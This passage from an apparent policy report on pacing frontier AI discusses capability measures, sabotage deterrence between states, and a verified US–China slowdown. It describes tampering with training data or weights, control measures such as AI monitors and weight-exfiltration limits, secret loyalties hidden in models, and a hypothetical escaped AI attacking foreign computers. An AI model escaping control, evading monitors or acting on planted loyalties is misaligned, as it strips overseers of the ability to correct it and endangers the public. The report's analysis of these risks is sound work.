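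Such limits need a measure of ability that every company accepts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the words that actually appear had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

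Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit could be a minimum perplexity for new models, which a developer may go below only after showing that its safeguards are adequate.

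Perplexity is a useful measure because it applies to any kind of text and does not reach a maximum as quickly as a test with a fixed set of questions. According to Parekh, Amodei credited OpenAI with proposing it.

Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. A model may predict text very well yet be poor at running a project for a week, or the reverse.

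He also thinks companies could easily game it. For example, a company could alter its model to report less confident predictions. If the model halved the probability it gave every correct word, its perplexity would double, but it might still rank the possible words in the same order and work just as well.

Finally, Kaplan warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at its work without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep advancing, but it would be relying more on the kind of training that makes Agent-4 misaligned in *AI 2027*.

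These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone. Companies could combine it with tests of long projects, hacking and AI research, though people could argue about each of those tests too. Even a perfect measure of ability would only determine when a company must demonstrate its safeguards. People would still have to decide which safeguards were adequate, as they would under Amodei's law.

### Is it far too little?

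Lifland welcomes most of Amodei's proposals but wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that the Americans were serious about a joint slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that inspiring other companies to match them justifies a faster race. Häggström had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85. He objects most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too, because he thinks anyone on course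 to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

His position is called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". A reader of StanislavKrym's post uses rough numbers to defend Anthropic against it. If advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic.

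This calculation leaves out the possibility that Anthropic carries on but doesn't finish first, and the possibility that stopping persuades governments to act. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of winning the race, carrying on raises the odds of a good outcome only from 60% to about 67%. If an international agreement would raise the odds to 95%, stopping is then better as long as it has more than a 19% chance of bringing one about. If Anthropic were certain to win, that chance would have to exceed 57%.

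A leading company's decision to stop would be a far more dramatic warning than an essay. But one of Clymer's readers expected other companies to ignore Anthropic if it stopped, and no leading company has tried. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of how others would react, because OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would resume training.

### Who gains from the rules?

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that an established company was seeking rules that served its own interests. Anthropic could easily afford the assessments and evaluators the law would require, while a small company approaching the frontier might struggle to pay for them. Amodei also wants tighter export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

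Other parts of the plan count against the accusation. Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt, and the waiting period would restrain whichever companies had the strongest new models, probably including Anthropic. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably also ask for protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, but Amodei opposes both protections. Sacks's criticism is strongest on the details that Amodei leaves open, such as who would license the testers and how close to the frontier a company must be for the law to apply.

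### Losing ground to China

President Trump made the most politically powerful objection in September, when he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. An American law would not bind Chinese companies. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security.

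Whether the American lead is long enough depends on the precaution. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would set American companies back 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. If Chinese companies kept their present pace and were 6 to 12 months behind, the wait would use up roughly 30% to 80% of the American lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait would shorten the lead by a few weeks.

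Chinese companies might not gain all of this ground, because those that rely on distillation or stolen methods would have less to copy. Better security would help too, and Anthropic says it is using its delay partly to improve security.

The compute cap is much harder to reconcile with staying ahead. Delaying American AI by a year would use up the whole lead, even if the lead is as long as Amodei's highest estimate. The United States could adopt such a cap and stay ahead only if it slowed China by a similar amount, either by cutting off its supply of chips or by reaching an agreement with it.

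## What rival states would do: sabotage threats and a verified agreement

China can slow the United States down too. A government that thinks a foreign company is about to build superintelligence could damage the company's computers or threaten to do so. It could also offer to hold back its own companies if the other side does the same. Its choice depends on what it fears and how much it can see of the other side's AI development.

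### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no major power would let a rival finish such a project. The rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose control of its system, and either outcome could be fatal for everyone else. A state that sees a rival getting close will therefore sabotage the project first. Because every state expects this, none makes an open bid for dominance.

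They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because an attack would bring a devastating reply. They describe several steps that a threatened state could take, from the quietest to the most violent:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the weights or the training process, so that the finished model disappoints its developers.
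3. Hackers openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces attack the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his colleagues think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. To keep a dispute from getting out of hand, they want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their data centres to recognise harmless ones.

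A simple calculation shows what the threatened state has to weigh. Suppose it thinks the rival's project has a probability d of ruining it. An attack would prevent this with probability s, but would start a war with probability w. If the war would be as bad as the ruin, attacking is worthwhile when

s × d > w

With s = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the state should accept up to a 30% risk of war. If d is 0.1, it should accept no more than 5%. Two governments can therefore disagree about whether the same attack is prudent because they estimate d differently, and neither can measure it.

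### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden.

Satellites can show how many data centres a country is building, but not what the chips inside are doing. Companies can also use a model before announcing it, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. Spies could learn more than satellites, since AI companies are much less secure than missile bases. But a spy's report may be wrong, and a government would have to decide whether to risk a war over it. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when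 states are more likely to miscalculate, and concludes that faster development could make the world more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that speed is already driving companies to cut corners and could lead to catastrophic accidents, misuse or war.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. If an attack halved the leader's pace for six months, the leader would lose three months of progress, only half of a six-month lead. The leader may have copies of the weights elsewhere, and its researchers would still know their methods. The attacker would need to strike repeatedly while the leader moved its work to better-protected sites.

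It is also unclear when a state should strike. Full automation of AI research is the obvious red line, but companies are approaching it in small steps. If a government had drawn the line at AI progress twice as fast as before, METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic had roughly reached that line by October 2026. Supporters of deterrence can answer that nuclear powers have also lived with vague red lines, but those powers had decades to learn how their opponents would interpret them.

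A fast takeoff could be over before a rival responds. If a government needs three months to confirm what is happening, two to decide and one to attack, it can interrupt a takeoff that lasts a year, but not one that lasts four months. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has a reason to attack before the takeoff starts, on weaker evidence. This makes deterrence most dangerous when takeoff is fast, which is also when the leader has the most to gain by racing.

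The whole argument assumes that states expect superintelligence to bring dominance. James Fearon, also writing for Perry World House, contends that AGI will leave nuclear powers as vulnerable to one another as they are now. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state has less reason to fear conquest and less reason to sabotage rivals. China's government may not expect dominance either. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout the economy and were not aiming for AGI. A government with these priorities might not respond to American progress until very late, but it might also give up the race more easily.

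In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics by arguing that the threat of sabotage, even if imperfect, is better than the alternatives. The threat does give a leading company a reason not to race in secret, since a rival that discovers the project late may assume the worst. But an agreement that each side can check would be much better than a threat that depends on guesswork.

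### Plan A: a verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which also describes burning the lead, recommends such an agreement. The project calls it Plan A and presents it as the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Hamamoto's summary, the American president proposes a slowdown in 2029. China accepts because it is worried about job losses, rogue AI and what the United States might do to it after winning the race. The two countries stop all new training while they count each other's chips, though companies can keep selling the models they already have. Most of the world joins by the end of the year.

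Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- **Buy time.** Regulators slow progress whenever they need to in order to be confident that it is safe.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they design, train and align their models. What customers do with the models stays private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a monopoly.
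- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, both sides lose the computing power they have added since it began.

AI improves under these rules until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field. The countries then stop making it more capable and use it for alignment research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, safety at this stage depends mainly on control. The AIs run in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying out the weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. These controls wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so nobody builds one until alignment research has made much more progress.

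The fourth principle is based on deterrence. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side's forces could easily reach them. If the deal collapses, each country can destroy the other's new chips without attacking its homeland. Kokotajlo also suggests off switches that the rival controls. Without some such arrangement, the slowdown would make a later race more dangerous. By 2034, the world has about 200 times as much AI computing power as when the deal begins. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this build-up "dry tinder", because companies could quickly turn it to AI research if regulation failed.

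### Public methods, secret weights

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their research but keep their model weights private to limit misuse. Publishing their methods would let outside researchers spot dangerous practices and make it much harder for a company to hide a secret loyalty in a model that an army or government relies on.

Bostrom worried that publishing methods would tighten the race and leave less time for safety. Under Plan A, a tight race does much less harm because regulators set the pace for everyone. Publication also helps slow research, since companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that their competitors can use immediately. But Romeo Dean, a co-author of Plan A, has conceded that this effect is not enough and that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

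The first developer would have to give up a great deal. A METR employee writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to reveal extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system in which outside auditors see what the public can't. That would protect some of the companies' secrets, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors, as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic already do.

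Publication is also hard to reconcile with the fourth principle. One reader pointed out to the AI Futures Project that governments cannot make the world forget a published method. Another warned that people could use new methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous. The project responds by proposing to get most progress from additional chips, which inspectors can count and either side can destroy.

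### Checking a rival's computers

Governments can check chips more easily than software. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, points out that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier AI. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines they need.

In the scenario, inspectors begin with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a common Nvidia chip. Within a year they have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800. They compare sales records with satellite images and offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports missing chips. Each side ends up confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Alexander says inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

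The inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, checking only totals, such as the share of computing power that goes to training, would probably not be enough between states that distrust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a stricter method, in which technicians install simple devices in each data centre to record its work. A separate data centre, which both sides have inspected, then checks the records without revealing private data.

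The inspectors would not have to check everything. Suppose a cheater hides forbidden training in 1% of a data centre's tasks, and inspectors examine n tasks at random. Their chance of finding at least one forbidden task is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 95% for 300 tasks. The calculation assumes that the cheater can't alter the records or steer the inspectors towards innocent tasks, so the devices must be very hard to tamper with.

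The equipment does not yet exist in the form Plan A needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that serious work could make such checks possible within a few years, while Alexander thinks one or two years would be enough. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and add 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. Cost is therefore a much smaller obstacle than having to admit a rival's inspectors.

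### Sabotage, racing or a complete halt

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with other courses the United States could take, including Plan C, burning the lead. The table gives Eli Lifland's estimates for three of the others and the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each happening.

| Course | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
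|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China (Plan B) | 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Race (Plan D) | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

In Plan B, the United States merges its leading AI companies into a project under the president and sabotages China's AI programme to gain time for safety work. China fights back, and the conflict escalates from hacking to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president has to choose between trusting the AIs with further development and risking a war. The authors also fear that a government would carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown. That would add an earlier conflict and more concentrated power to the dangers of racing.

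Plan D is the default, and all five authors who gave odds consider it the most likely. Under Plan D, companies spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety. AI automates coding in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives about a year later. Safety researchers get about 200 person-years of work done before AI can take over, compared with a million under Plan A. Most of the authors expect the companies to lose control of the AI. Even if the companies keep control, the authors think a president or chief executive would be tempted to become a dictator, and other states might go to war to prevent American domination.

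Even an unlikely deal seems worth pursuing on Lifland's figures. If diplomacy moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover would rise by almost five points. But Plan A is still very dangerous, with a chance of total catastrophe that Kokotajlo puts at about 15% and compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

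Plan S stops frontier development indefinitely. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside estimates say GPT-4 took. It would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, but people could keep using existing AI.

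*AI 2040* is sympathetic to a halt and says it might be better than its own plan. A halt is simpler, so inexperienced regulators are less likely to get it wrong. But *AI 2040* expects a halt to collapse eventually, and alignment researchers would have learned less by then because they would have had only weaker AI to study.

The choice depends partly on how long a deal can last. Plan A gives its deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening before 2040, which is a risk of about 6% a year over 11 years. At that rate, a 30-year halt would have a 15% chance of surviving. A halt could last longer if it were easier to enforce, for instance because countries had destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. One reader proposed this to the AI Futures Project, estimating that it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI again. Kokotajlo replied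 that the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a bigger advantage if nobody else had many.

### Hidden projects and better algorithms

A government could sign the deal and keep a secret project. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the authors' estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal. Their middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before inspectors find any. The authors think such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. They give it about a 10% chance of secretly building AI that matches top experts in every field before 2040. They therefore consider a hidden project less likely to ruin Plan A than a political breakdown.

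A much more efficient algorithm would change this calculation. The same reader estimates that a human brain does at most about as much computing as one H100. If someone learned to build AI as efficient as a brain, the hidden chips could run more than a million copies. The authors reply that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, and that people have long looked for brain-like designs without success. This is reasonable evidence about human researchers, but weaker evidence about the millions of expert-level AIs that Plan A would create.

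Another reader therefore wanted to ban researchers from sharing important discoveries. Chinese officials would work in American laboratories and vice versa, and only people with security clearance could see the results. Kokotajlo was open to a stricter version of the plan but thought that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Lukas Finnveden added that if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly use it, and neither could tell whether the other was.

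Regulators may also fail to hold algorithms back. One reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of an improvement, which competitors copy before an understaffed American agency notices a possible danger. By then, the president has other crises to deal with. The reader doubted that such a system would slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and trusted governments more to control physical objects such as chips. A variant of Plan A therefore sharply restricts the supply of chips, which would also slow algorithmic progress. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave less computing power available for a sudden burst of AI progress, so it looks like the safer version if governments would accept much slower economic growth.

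China might also refuse a deal that preserved the American lead, and the United States might refuse any other kind. One reader objected that the paper treats China as a single actor, though China's leaders could lose power at home even if the country became richer. Another replied that those leaders would be in greater danger if the United States won the race.

### What a leading company can do

No company can sign a treaty with China or admit its inspectors on its own. But it can offer to stop if its competitors do, which is much less risky than stopping alone. With the payoffs of the trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 4 and mutual racing is worth 2. Suppose the company keeps going until it can see that its rival has stopped too, and that the rival accepts with probability p. Its average payoff is

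4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Simply racing is worth 2 + p, so the conditional offer is better if there is any chance the rival will accept it. The company loses nothing if the rival refuses. However, this depends on each side being able to see whether the other has stopped.

A company can help make a verified agreement possible. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to set up divisions that build verification devices, auditing tools that protect customers' privacy, and equipment that restricts data centres to running existing models. A company could test these in its own data centres now. It could also publish what its unreleased systems can do and how much they speed up its research. Publishing this would give governments more time to negotiate, though it might alarm a rival that was already considering sabotage. Showing that outsiders can check the company's restraint would reduce that risk.

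The agreement is easier to enforce if it starts early, because a secret project is much more dangerous when it begins with AI that can already do most AI research. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The AI Futures Project now thinks the United States should probably regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Regulating American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Hamamoto describes the group's tentative options from August. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier, several times longer than the wait Amodei proposes. Another would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power for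 serving outside customers and 25% for safety work that others can inspect. A leading company could adopt either rule on its own, but it would fall behind if its American competitors didn't follow.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China had begun to discuss AI by December 2026 but were nowhere near a verified slowdown. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

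Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

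None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, a count of chips or a right to inspect data centres. Even so, an incident channel could help in a crisis. If an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers, the United States could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack. Regular contact could also prepare officials for more ambitious cooperation. Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), compares Plan A to the American alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two countries' staffs worked together constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project.

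Other governments are pressing for broader rules. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China had not.

Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He, or the president who takes office in 2029, would have to abandon that position before the United States could adopt even the domestic rules Kokotajlo wants to start with.
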